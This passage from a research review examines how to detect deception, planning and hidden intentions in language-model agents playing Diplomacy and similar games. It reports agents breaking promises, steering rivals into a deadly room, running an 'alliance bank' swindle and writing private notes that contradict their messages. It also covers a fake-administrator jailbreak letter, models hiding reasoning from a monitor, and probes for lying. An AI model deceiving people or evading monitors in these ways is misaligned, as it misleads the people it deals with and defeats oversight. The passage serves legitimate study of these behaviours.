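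It wouldn't yet show deception, because France might have meant to keep its promise. It could help to make a second change, in which the experimenter privately tells France that its army can't leave Burgundy this turn, while Germany sees the same board as before. An honest France can still write the same letter, but a France that wrote it to cover an attack no longer has a reason to.

The test also sets a low bar for what counts as an intention. Anything that changes its behavior once an outcome is secured can pass, including a thermostat that stops heating because somebody lit a fire. A positive result therefore shows that France's letters depend on what happens to Munich, but not how the agent represents Munich or Germany. The formal definition also covers only a single decision, and the work of extending it to a long game with hundreds of letters and orders is unfinished.

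### Replaying one turn of Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues built software that makes such replays practical. It turns the board into text, listing for each unit the nearest enemy units and supply centres and the routes to them. It also gives each model its current goals, a private diary and its own rating of every other player, on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The models can send each other public and private messages.

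Replaying one saved turn, a method called Critical State Analysis, takes about one-eightieth as much computation as playing the same number of full games. A set of 120 replays can cost less than $10. The method is well suited to finding out what prompted a letter or an order, but it can't measure a lie's effects three years later in the game.

Duffy and colleagues noticed that orders from earlier turns tended to influence the models. When they left the order history out of the prompt, Devstral-Small, a small model playing all seven countries, gave more successful orders. This matters for observers trying to recognise a plan, because an agent that attacks Belgium three turns running may be copying earlier orders as well as pursuing a goal.

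For their persuasion trials, they set up a position in 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey (France, according to an appendix) had one turn of negotiations to improve the others' opinion of it, using a method prescribed by the prompt: reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness or a "jailbreak". The jailbreak was a fake administrator's command, pasted into a letter, that ordered the recipient to obey. Three models played Turkey, with 20 trials of each method, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers.

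An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. The jailbreak succeeded 31 per cent of the time and lying 11 per cent. Apologies also worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness, which almost never succeeded.

Because the researchers assigned the methods, the comparison isn't distorted by players' tendency to lie in certain kinds of position. But it measures how susceptible Mistral-Small is. It can't show that the persuading models were inclined to deceive, since the prompt told them to, and even the "sincere" apologies were written on instruction. Success was also measured only by how a player labeled Turkey, and a player could upgrade it from "enemy" to "unfriendly" and attack it anyway.

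In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues removed negotiation altogether, whereas Wongkamjan and colleagues only restricted Cicero's messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was 0.65 points with negotiation, which could easily be chance, and 3.1 points without it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that when o3 could negotiate, its good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory.

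This would be a striking form of restraint, but they tested each gap separately and did not test whether the gap had grown. Silence also removed Kimi-K2's threats and changed how the six opponents played. A replay could test the idea more directly by keeping the letters and changing only o3's ratings of its neighbours from friendly to neutral. If o3 then attacked them more often, the friendly ratings would be part of what had held it back.

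### What counts as a betrayal

Four models each played France in eight games on the same harness, without any experimental change. They broke roughly 60 to 78 per cent of their promises of support and joint attack, which looks like a direct measure of treachery.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted the promises from France's messages, including explicit commitments, suggestions such as "Let's..." and conditional offers. A second copy then compared each promise with France's next orders. Duffy and colleagues counted a promise as broken if France violated it directly or indirectly (for example, by supporting someone else's attack), or failed to carry it out.

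| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10% | 23% | 25% | 30% |
| Non-aggression or protection | 19% | 29% | 34% | 49% |
| Joint attack | 60% | 78% | 62% | 62% |
| Support | 66% | 76% | 74% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues see in this pattern "an emergent understanding of strategic cost", because the models kept the promises that required little sacrifice and broke those that would have limited their freedom. A simpler explanation is that France can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires one particular order in the correct notation. Many of the smaller models held their units more than half the time, and support orders were rare and often invalid.

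The counting rules raise the figure too. The judge checks only the next set of orders, so a promise about next year may count as broken this year. It also decides from the sender's actions, so it may count France as breaking a promise to help when that help depended on something England never did. An experimenter could find out how many failures were clerical by giving the model its promised support order, already written correctly, and seeing whether the model used it.

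The lower rates in the table are better evidence of unreliability. To break a non-aggression pact, France usually has to move against its partner, although this category also includes promises of protection, which France can break by doing nothing. Kimi-K2 broke 49 per cent of its promises in this category and 30 per cent of its neutrality promises, compared with 19 and 10 per cent for Gemini. Kimi-K2's choice of promises explains little of the gap between their overall rates. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would have broken about 48 per cent instead of 51, still well above Gemini's 35.

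Even so, the rates don't show when Kimi-K2 decided to break its word. The second judge had to label each betrayal as opportunistic, strategic, chaotic or made under pressure, and "strategic" meant part of a calculated long-term plan. The judge therefore had to distinguish planned deceit from a change of mind, using little more than a promise and some orders. In a check on 50 messages, three versions of the judge agreed 84 per cent of the time, but all three were GPT-4o at different settings, so they could share the same mistakes.

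The sample is also narrow. Duffy and colleagues tested the models only as France, allowed three rounds of messages per turn, and stopped the games in 1925. Most opponents were Mistral-Small or Devstral-Small, and stronger opponents might punish a broken promise more severely.

Two cases from Duffy and colleagues illustrate the earlier point that Kimi-K2 plays more harshly against weak opponents. Playing France, Kimi-K2 ordered Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to withdraw two armies. Italy complied, and Kimi-K2 later invaded anyway. Playing Turkey against o3's Russia, Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire and had lost its last supply centre by the autumn of 1905. The country, the board and the letters also differed between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent.

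A cleaner experiment would hold Turkey's position fixed and vary Russia's letters separately from its record of past moves. If Kimi-K2 gave way to a harsh letter even from a Russia that had played badly, it would be responding to the letter's tone rather than to its estimate of Russia's strength.

### Games in which the wants are known

In Diplomacy, an observer can't look up how much Germany values Belgium. Other negotiation games solve this problem by giving each player a private list of how many points each item is worth. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deal or No Deal?*, an early experiment with neural-network agents. Two players exchanged messages in English to divide up books, hats and balls, which each player valued differently. The researchers found agents feigning interest in an item worth nothing to them so that they could later appear to compromise by giving it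 up.

The values were recorded, so it was possible to check whether the interest was real. It's harder to say whether an agent asked for the hats *in order to* give them up, since it may have been imitating people who used the same trick in the conversations it learned from. The test of intention could help, because an agent that wanted the hats only as a bargaining chip should stop asking for them if the other player had already agreed to hand over the books.

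*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to negotiations among several parties. Its language-model agents represented groups with a stake in a development project. Each agent had secret scores for the possible terms and needed a minimum total to accept a deal. The researchers could also instruct an agent to be greedy or to sabotage the talks, so they knew its assigned aim as well as its scores.

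Researchers can use score sheets like these to test the information claim. They can stop the talks, privately ask one agent what another party cares about most, and check the answer against that party's score sheet. But a correct answer proves little if the agent could have guessed it from the party's name, such as that an environmental group cares about the environment. A better experiment would secretly give that group most of its points for jobs and see whether the other agents revised their guesses as it turned down offers that favored the environment. It should also check whether the agents' offers changed at the same time, because an agent might name its rival's priorities correctly and then ignore them when writing its offers.

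Diplomacy offers only a rough substitute. Duffy and colleagues compared the rating each player gave another with the rating it got back. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek gave matching ratings 60 to 70 per cent of the time, while in over 40 per cent of cases GPT-4o rated the other player lower than that player rated it. Each player reported how it regarded the other, not how it thought the other regarded it, so the comparison doesn't test whether it knew the other's view. Two players who both start at neutral will also match without knowing anything about each other.

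*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) replaced some of the opponents with short programs, so that their behavior was completely known. In the game, four players collect sets of animal cards through auctions and face-down offers of money. They can't chat, but they can bluff by offering only money cards worth zero and hoping that the opponent accepts without looking. Any positive counter-offer defeats the bluff.

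One of the programs, EconomyAgent, bluffs only when it estimates that a counter-offer is unlikely. About 31 per cent of its offers were worthless, a higher share than for any of the language models. Another program, TrackerAgent, counts cards and estimates how much money its rivals have, and it ranked above six of the seven language models. A player can therefore adapt its bluffs to its opponents using only forecasts and some record-keeping, so adaptive bluffing by a language model is weak evidence that it models what any player wants.

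The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, offered nothing to opponents who had run out of money and more than 500 coins to rich ones contesting valuable animals. An opponent with no money can't beat an offer of zero, and the player who started the trade wins after three ties. Müller and Müller describe the zero offers as bluffs, but they would work even if the opponent could see the cards, so they require a good grasp of the rules and no deception.

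Müller and Müller also varied the mix of programs. The models did worst against mixes with two TrackerAgents, and only Gemini 3 Flash still won most of those games. So a model's success at bluffing or bidding against one mix is a poor predictor of its success against another.

### Changing what the other players know

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) changed one fact about the other players. Four agents must choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent scores 2 points if it is alone in a food room, 1 if it shares the room with one other agent, and 0 if it shares with more. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room is deadly. The others don't know that anyone has this information, and nobody tells the informed agent to deceive them.

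Casey and colleagues count the informed agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others. By this broad standard, eight recent models were deceptive in 73 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another player in 90 per cent of its runs, which is close to what most people mean by deception. Grok 4.6 mostly kept silent or went along with a plan that put someone else there. The stricter definition used earlier might not cover this behaviour.

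The researchers then told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90 per cent to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100 to 18 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In a separate condition, they told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5's deception rate changed much, falling to 76 per cent.

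Casey and colleagues suspect that the first change worked because the others began pressing the informed agent to identify itself, forcing it to confess or lie. The number of runs with false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge rose from 1 to 42, and 28 of these runs came from Grok 4.6. The six models that became more honest may have calculated that secrecy would no longer work, or they may be willing to mislead people but not to answer a direct question falsely. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by having a player ask the question in the original game, where nobody has reason to suspect that any player is informed.

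Deception also brought the informed agents little benefit. They got a food room to themselves in 91 per cent of all runs, whether or not they were honest. An observer would have found almost no motive for deception in what the agents gained, although the agents may have expected to gain from it.

The consequences for the victims also do not show how honest the informed agent was. In the original game, somebody entered the death room in 81 per cent of the runs in which the informed agent named it, partly because the others doubted the warning. Once the players knew that one of them was informed, somebody entered it in only 1 of 229 such runs.

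### Whose goal the agent is pursuing

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role play with large language models* that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On this view, a lie may serve the character's goal without the model itself having that goal. This objection to inferring a model's goals from its play is strong in Diplomacy, where the standard prompt from Duffy and colleagues includes the instructions "Achieve world domination" and "Expand aggressively" for each model. Agents in Four Bridges are likewise told to maximise their scores, and the informed agent is told that its knowledge is secret.

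The test of intention can't resolve this objection, because an agent can pass it with a goal that came entirely from the prompt, as GPT-4 did when it tried to make a user say "banana". The test can show that a letter served a goal within the game, but researchers have to change the agent's role to learn whether the goal would persist.

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) designed the game *LieCraft* partly to deal with this problem. They borrow the idea of the "magic circle", a space in which players suspend ordinary social rules, and argue that models behave differently when they recognise that they are playing a game. In LieCraft, five players secretly choose whether to cooperate on a series of missions or sabotage them. The rules stay the same across ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. One setting reverses the usual morality by placing undercover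 police among criminals.

Olson and colleagues report that all 12 models they tested were willing to act unethically, hide their intentions and lie. Letting players choose their roles removes the instruction to be a traitor, but the scoring still gives them an incentive to be one. The designers set the points so that a lone saboteur could expect to earn 3 to 10 more points than a cooperator, as compensation for the risk of exposure. So a model that sabotages a mission may simply be trying to score well.

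Two changes could together separate the main explanations. One is to award points for kept promises instead of supply centres, while keeping Diplomacy's rules and language. The other is to keep the original incentives but present them as a dispute between hospitals, without mentioning a game.

| Why the agent betrays others | When points reward kept promises | When the game becomes a hospital dispute |
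|---|---|---|
| It pursues the goal in its prompt | Betrayals fall | Betrayals continue |
| It imitates how people play treacherous games | Betrayals continue | Betrayals fall |
| It has a tendency that outlasts the role | Betrayals continue | Betrayals continue |

Real agents may show a mixture of these patterns, and a model might still recognise the hospital dispute as a test. An agent surrounded by schemers may also just be copying their letters. To check this, researchers could replace the schemers with programs that write plainly and always keep their word. If France betrayed these programs as often as it betrayed the schemers, copying couldn't explain the betrayals.

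## What agents write in private reasoning and diaries

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The software that runs a game can also give an agent a private diary, as Duffy and colleagues do in Diplomacy. The other players see neither, so an agent would seem to have no reason to pretend in either.

An agent's diary may not reveal its actual plans, because the same network writes both the diary and the letters to other players. Asking an agent to mark its own lies raises the same doubt. A language model learned to write diaries from human text, including fiction about schemers, so it may produce the entry that suits the character it is playing. This doubt would remain even if the French agent had written "Offer help with Belgium, then take Munich" in its diary before it wrote to England, though most readers would take that entry as proof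 of planning.

An agent rereads its diary on later turns, which it usually doesn't do with its chain of thought. Even if an entry gives a false reason for France's spring orders, the entry becomes part of the prompt in autumn and can influence what France does then.

### Payne's crisis simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) collected about 780,000 words of private text from three models playing the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

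Every turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the crisis, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty. In the second phase, it forecast the opponent's next action. In the decision phase, it announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000 to measure how far forecasts and signals were from the actions chosen. The models couldn't see these scores.

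In the reflection phase, each model is asked how well its opponent predicts its moves and judges its credibility, although Payne writes that the models produced their assessments of each other "unprompted". The resulting notes show that a model can answer sensibly when asked what its rival believes, but not that it would have considered the question without being asked.

The instructions supplied some of the content too. They describe one of the two leaders, Premier Beta, as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado", but "ultimately calculating". Playing Beta, Gemini wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado" while its decisions were calculating. Payne presents this as a conscious strategy, but it closely paraphrases the instructions, and Claude wrote a similar line when it played Beta against itself. The instructions can't fully explain this, because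 all three models played both leaders, yet Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, Claude in 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 in none.

Claude also noted that an opponent had shown "deceptive signaling followed by major escalation in 4 of the last 5 turns". The software shows each model its opponent's last five turns and labels large gaps between signal and action, so Claude may have been summarising the display rather than making its own judgement of the opponent's character.

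### How accurate the forecasts were

The forecasts are better evidence than the assessments, because the next action shows whether each one was right.

| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be less aggressive than they were, by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated their aggression by 55 points.

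These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the error from always forecasting that the opponent will repeat its last action. The scale also makes some forecasts much easier than others. All the conventional military and diplomatic options score between 3 and 100, so someone who always forecast 50 would be within 50 points of all of them. Most nuclear options are at least 75 points from the next, so a forecast that is one step off usually counts as a failure. The models also faced different opponents. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts came from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

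In some of the worst forecasts, the model wrote down the right consideration but gave it too little weight. On the eleventh turn of a twelve-turn game, Claude was far ahead of GPT-5.2 and wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed to have internal constraints on using nuclear weapons, "but desperation may override those constraints". Claude then forecast a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike, which scores 850, and won. In the terms used earlier, a note like this supports the information claim better than the use claim.

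The games also lack most of what makes Diplomacy hard to interpret, because they have only two players, and neither has an ally to reassure or a third player to mislead. As in chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each model mainly has to judge how far its opponent will go. Payne leaves crises with more than two parties to future work.

### Signals, actions and an accident

GPT-5.2's actions came within 50 points of its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Payne treats the gaps as attempts at deception. But the paper is inconsistent about when a signal arrives. In one passage, signals are a channel of communication within the turn, while in another, a player sees its opponent's signal only on the next turn. If the second is right, a false signal can't mislead the opponent about the current action, because the opponent learns of the signal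 and the action together. It could still affect how the opponent reads later signals.

Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the action scored below 200, but exceeded them 60 to 70 per cent of the time at higher levels. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it later. Part of the pattern comes from the scale, since signals and actions at the low end are close together anyway.

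The private text only partly supports the rest of this account. Payne presents Claude's statement that it is escalating well above its "predicted opponent action" as evidence that it acknowledged the strategy. But Claude is comparing its action with its forecast of the opponent's action, and it doesn't mention its own signal. The prompt also required models to give such an explanation whenever their action matched or exceeded their forecast.

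*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the experiment, contains a better passage. As it launched a nuclear attack, Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected more restraint and that the attack "exploits that miscalculation". This is good evidence that Claude was exploiting its reputation for restraint on that turn. To show that it had held back earlier to gain that reputation, we would need a note from one of those turns.

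In another game, the private text was a better guide to GPT-5.2's intent than the outcome was. GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, worth 725 points, and chose that action. The simulation then replaced it with an all-out attack on cities, worth 1,000 points, as it sometimes does with nuclear-level actions to represent accidents. GPT-5.2's private explanation described strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which matched the action it chose. An observer who saw only the signal and the outcome would have counted the signal as a lie.

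Payne also asks whether the written reasoning drives the decisions. The software passes each phase's text to the next, so the model can't write its reflection to justify an action it has already stated. He adds that Claude explained why it would threaten a strategic strike but not launch one, and it never went further than the threat. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly noted that it was losing and stayed restrained anyway.

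A forecast written before an action may not have caused it, because the model may have been disposed towards that action before it wrote anything. A researcher could test this with the same software by replacing the forecast with its opposite just before the decision phase and seeing whether the action changed.

### Private notes in So Long Sucker

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950. It has four players, and only one can win, which requires betraying an ally. In January 2026, one developer ran 162 games between language models, which could use a tool to write notes hidden from the other players. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives results for 146 of these games, in which Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B (an OpenAI model with public weights), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played each other. In the other 16, all four players were copies of Gemini.

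In the most striking episodes, Gemini offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and later announced that the bank was closed. Gemini may have planned a swindle from the start, or it may have meant to return the chips and then found a better use for them. The messages would be the same in either case, but a private note written before the first deposit could show which happened.

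Gemini did write such a note on another occasion, planning to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while it told Yellow, "let's work together!" The note directly contradicts the message, so an observer doesn't have to wait for a broken promise to detect the deception. The observer can also check the planned order of events against the game record.

The totals are less useful than this example. Apart Research counts 107 contradictions between private thoughts and public statements: 41 by Gemini, 38 by Kimi, 19 by Qwen and 9 by GPT-OSS. But it also reports on the same page that GPT-OSS never used the note tool, so GPT-OSS had no notes to contradict. Another published summary of the experiment attributes all 107 to Gemini. The count of 237 "gaslighting phrases" from Gemini is also doubtful. It equals the total number of times Gemini wrote "Look at the board", "Obviously", "As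 promised" and "You're hallucinating". Some of these remarks may have been fair, since one person who tried the game reported that a model, apparently Kimi, kept making mistakes about who held what.

Apart Research's main claim is that deception becomes more effective as the game gets more complex. Its evidence is that Gemini's share of wins rose from 9 per cent in short games without chat to 90 per cent in long games with chat, so the rise may be partly due to chat.

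| Gemini's share of wins | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Without chat | 9% | 70% |
| With chat | 35% | 90% |

Gemini improved slightly more without chat than with it, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than persuasive messages. There were also few long games, probably about ten of each kind, judging by the round percentages.

When four copies of Gemini played each other, the alliance bank disappeared. Instead, the copies made 377 mentions in 16 games of a "rotation protocol" for taking turns. The developer concluded that Gemini cooperates with its equals and exploits weaker players. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but identical players should win equally often whether they cooperate or scheme. The copies may also have picked up the phrase from each other's messages. To test the developer's explanation, a researcher could keep the opponents'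 messages fixed, change only what Gemini is told about their ability, and check whether its private notes mention the difference.

### The model that wrote no notes

Apart Research classifies GPT-OSS as a "bullshitter" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to misrepresent it. GPT-OSS never used the note tool, and Apart Research argues that it made plausible promises without any internal record of what was true.

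A model can keep track of the truth without writing it in an optional notebook. GPT-OSS won 67 per cent of the short games without chat, where promises couldn't help, so it must have followed the state of the board fairly well. It is also a reasoning model, so it writes a chain of thought before answering even if it never calls a separate tool. If the developer's software recorded that text, this might explain the nine contradictions, but the results page has no information on whether it did.

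The label may still be right about some of GPT-OSS's promises. GPT-OSS made 156 alliance proposals, compared with 23 from Gemini, and an agent that proposes alliances to everyone may have no view about which ones it will keep. A researcher could test this better by changing the facts behind a promise, for example by making it impossible for GPT-OSS to return borrowed chips and telling only GPT-OSS. If it still offered to return them as often as before and in the same terms, that would suggest it was indifferent to whether the promise was true.

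### Whether the text reflects the computation

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the considerations that produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but justified their choices with plausible reasoning that didn't mention the pattern.

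Those models wrote reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions and measured how often the models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

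An agent in Diplomacy could omit an influence in the same way. If the prompt instructs the agent playing France to expand aggressively, the agent may attack Munich for that reason but write in its diary only that Munich was undefended. The entry would be true, but it would leave out the instruction that led to the attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its behaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a second model read the reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a change to the prompt had influenced its answer. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes little or none, and the gap mostly closed when it wrote more.

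In one set of health questions, however, the gap remained even when Astra wrote at length. A change to the prompt shifted its answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought appeared unrelated to the change. But Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. We therefore can't assume an agent's private text is more candid than its public text.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI told models how to write their chain of thought, such as by avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

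These results show that a model can act on something its private text leaves out. They come from coding, health and quiz questions, and many of the tests told Astra to evade a monitor, so they don't show that agents hide their plans in negotiation games. In one evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write less. An experimenter who tells an agent that researchers will read its diary may therefore change what the agent records.

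OpenAI also found that Astra seems unable to hide reasoning inside unrelated text when it needs to write that reasoning down to complete the task. An agent might tell a simple lie without writing anything, but a betrayal that depends on three other players over several turns might require it to write out its reasoning. If so, an empty notebook would be better evidence against an elaborate plan than against a simple lie. Nobody has measured how complicated a Diplomacy plan must be before a model needs to write it down.

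### When a note is evidence of a plan

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent plans 20 per cent of its broken promises. It writes the plan down before 30 per cent of the planned ones and writes a similar note before 2 per cent of the unplanned ones. If we find such a note before a broken promise, the probability that the agent planned to break it rises from 20 to about 79 per cent. If we find no note, the probability falls only to about 15 per cent, because this agent usually doesn't write its plans down.

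The note is much weaker evidence if the agent tends to write as a villain. If such notes came before 15 per cent of the unplanned betrayals, finding one would raise the probability to only about 33 per cent. Researchers therefore have to count the schemes that an agent wrote down but never carried out, as well as those it did.

Specific notes are less likely to match later moves by chance. "Trust nobody and strike when the time comes" fits almost any game of Diplomacy, while a note by France to "take Munich in autumn, once England has committed its fleet to Belgium" gives a target, a time and a condition. Even a specific note should predict the attack better than the board position alone does, since many players would take an empty Munich without having planned to. France's notes would be good evidence of planning if they regularly distinguished the autumns in which it attacked from similar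 ones in which it didn't.

Researchers can also test whether a diary entry affects later moves by changing the entry. They could save the game after France writes the entry about Munich, then replace it in half of the replays with an equally long note about something else. If France attacked less often in those replays, the diary was helping to carry the plan from one turn to the next, whatever France's reasons for writing it. If France attacked just as often, it may have worked out the same move again from the board or found the plan in its letters. It may also have had reasons that it never wrote down, which researchers would have to look for in the model's activations.

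## Evidence from inside the model

If the agent playing France attacked Munich for a reason it never wrote down, that reason still had to affect the network's activations. Researchers who have a model's weights can record the activations, search them for patterns and change them while the model runs. They can often find a pattern that correlates with lying or with a hidden role. They have much more trouble establishing what the pattern represents and whether the agent's messages depend on it.

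### Probes, features and edits

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for lying, a researcher collects honest and dishonest texts, runs the model on each and records the activations h at a chosen layer. The probe turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the dishonest texts and close to 0 for the honest ones. The researcher then tests the probe on texts held back from training, and preferably also on a different kind of text, because the probe may have learned only the vocabulary of one dataset.

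Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen dishonest text a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

A probe's high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about what it predicts, but not that the agent uses that information. For example, a probe could probably recover the season from France's activations while France writes to Germany, because the season is in the prompt, but France might have written the same letter in any season. Likewise, a probe that recovered Germany's aim would support the claim that France's activations contain information about that aim, but wouldn't show whether France used it to write the letter.

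A probe also detects only what the researcher labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It converts the activations x into a much longer list, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then reconstructs an approximation of x from z. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and large totals in z, so only a few entries, called features, are active at a time. Researchers collect the passages in which a feature is most active and usually have a language model describe what they have in common. This description becomes the feature's label, and it can be wrong.

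Researchers test whether a pattern in the model's activations affects its behavior by editing that pattern. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv. Other edits remove a pattern or copy in activations from a different run. If strengthening an "honesty" feature makes France's letters more honest, and equally large changes in random directions don't, then the feature affects the letters.

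A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The agent might not use the information, or it might hold a second copy in another layer. A very large edit can also disrupt the model so badly that it writes nonsense.

### Impostors in *Among Us*

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tried these methods on the hidden-role game that Milkowski and Weninger later used. Each game had two impostors and five crewmates. The agents received the rules but no examples of deceptive play, and at each step they wrote a plan before choosing an action. The researchers ran 400 games between Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Phi-4, both of which have public weights.

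They trained their probes on Phi-4, using the last ten tokens of each text and the middle layer. Most of the training data was unrelated to the game. One set paired factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and another came from earlier research that contrasted honest and dishonest text. On the game records, a probe trained on the second set had an AUROC of 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying.

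This result is impressive for a probe that had never seen the game, but the probe may have detected something simpler than deception. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels by rating each step, using instructions that included the player's role and private thoughts, and its deception ratings closely matched the division between impostors and crewmates. The agent's own prompt also states its role, so a probe could do well just by recognising that the agent is an impostor. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility and noticed that their probes also responded to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

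The probes still worked when the researchers tested them on an agent's deceptive statement without its written reasoning. That makes it less likely that they depended on the agent's plan, but activations late in a text can carry information from much earlier, including the agent's role. The lying score could also reflect the role, because crewmates almost never lied. A better test would compare only statements made by impostors. Impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, so a probe for lying should score their false alibis higher than their true ones.

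A probe that recognised only the role would be useless in Diplomacy, which has no secret roles.

Probes trained to detect dishonesty didn't work on wrong answers to factual questions when nobody had told the model to pretend. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the model wasn't trying to be dishonest in those cases. When they gave it the start of a false answer about what happens if you cross your eyes for too long, it continued with a sensible remark about tired muscles. The probes may therefore respond to pretending, which would include playing a villain on request.

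The researchers also found that probes trained on smaller samples of the same data were about equally accurate but pointed in different directions. A successful probe therefore doesn't identify a unique direction for deception, and an edit along the probe's direction could miss whatever the model uses.

They then tested features from sparse autoencoders. These are the AUROCs for separating impostors from crewmates, with some of the labels shortened:

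| Label of the feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation or fraud | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception or lying | 0.182 |

The last feature was associated with crewmates, although someone who chose features by their labels would have picked it as a sign of an impostor. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think it may respond to text that analyses deception, which crewmates write when they discuss suspects.

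The researchers also tried to make impostors more honest by steering Llama with the best features. Weak steering didn't change how the impostors played, while strong steering made them ramble. One wrote "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY" and chose to wait as its first move. The researchers tried these settings by hand and didn't count results over many games, so they could have missed a subtle effect. The features may accompany an impostor's play without causing it, or the steering may have been too crude. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the detected features cause agents to deceive.

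### What others believe and what they want

The *Among Us* probes concern an agent's own role and honesty, whereas the information claim concerns what the agent knows about the other players. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, and Prakash and colleagues (2025) used short stories to study how models keep track of what characters believe. A story can make clear what each character has seen, so a researcher knows which belief to look for. What a negotiator wants is harder to study because the negotiator may hide it and it may become clear only over several turns.

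Researchers could get around this by giving Germany one of two secret aims, gaining a foothold in the west or keeping England off the Continent, and saving France's activations as it reads Germany's letters. They could then test whether a probe can recover the aim from those activations. The test should use turns on which Germany guards Belgium under both aims and never names either, so that the probe can't succeed by predicting that turn's order or detecting a word. The probe should also work when Austria or Turkey has a similar aim, because otherwise it may have learned only Germany's phrases.

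To test whether France uses its model of Germany's aim, the researchers could then copy the pattern for "foothold" into a game in which Germany wants to keep England out, leaving the board and the letters unchanged. If France then offered Germany help in Holland in exchange for Belgium, while France's letters to Turkey stayed the same, that would be good evidence that its model of Germany's aim shaped the offer.

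### An agent that trained on Diplomacy

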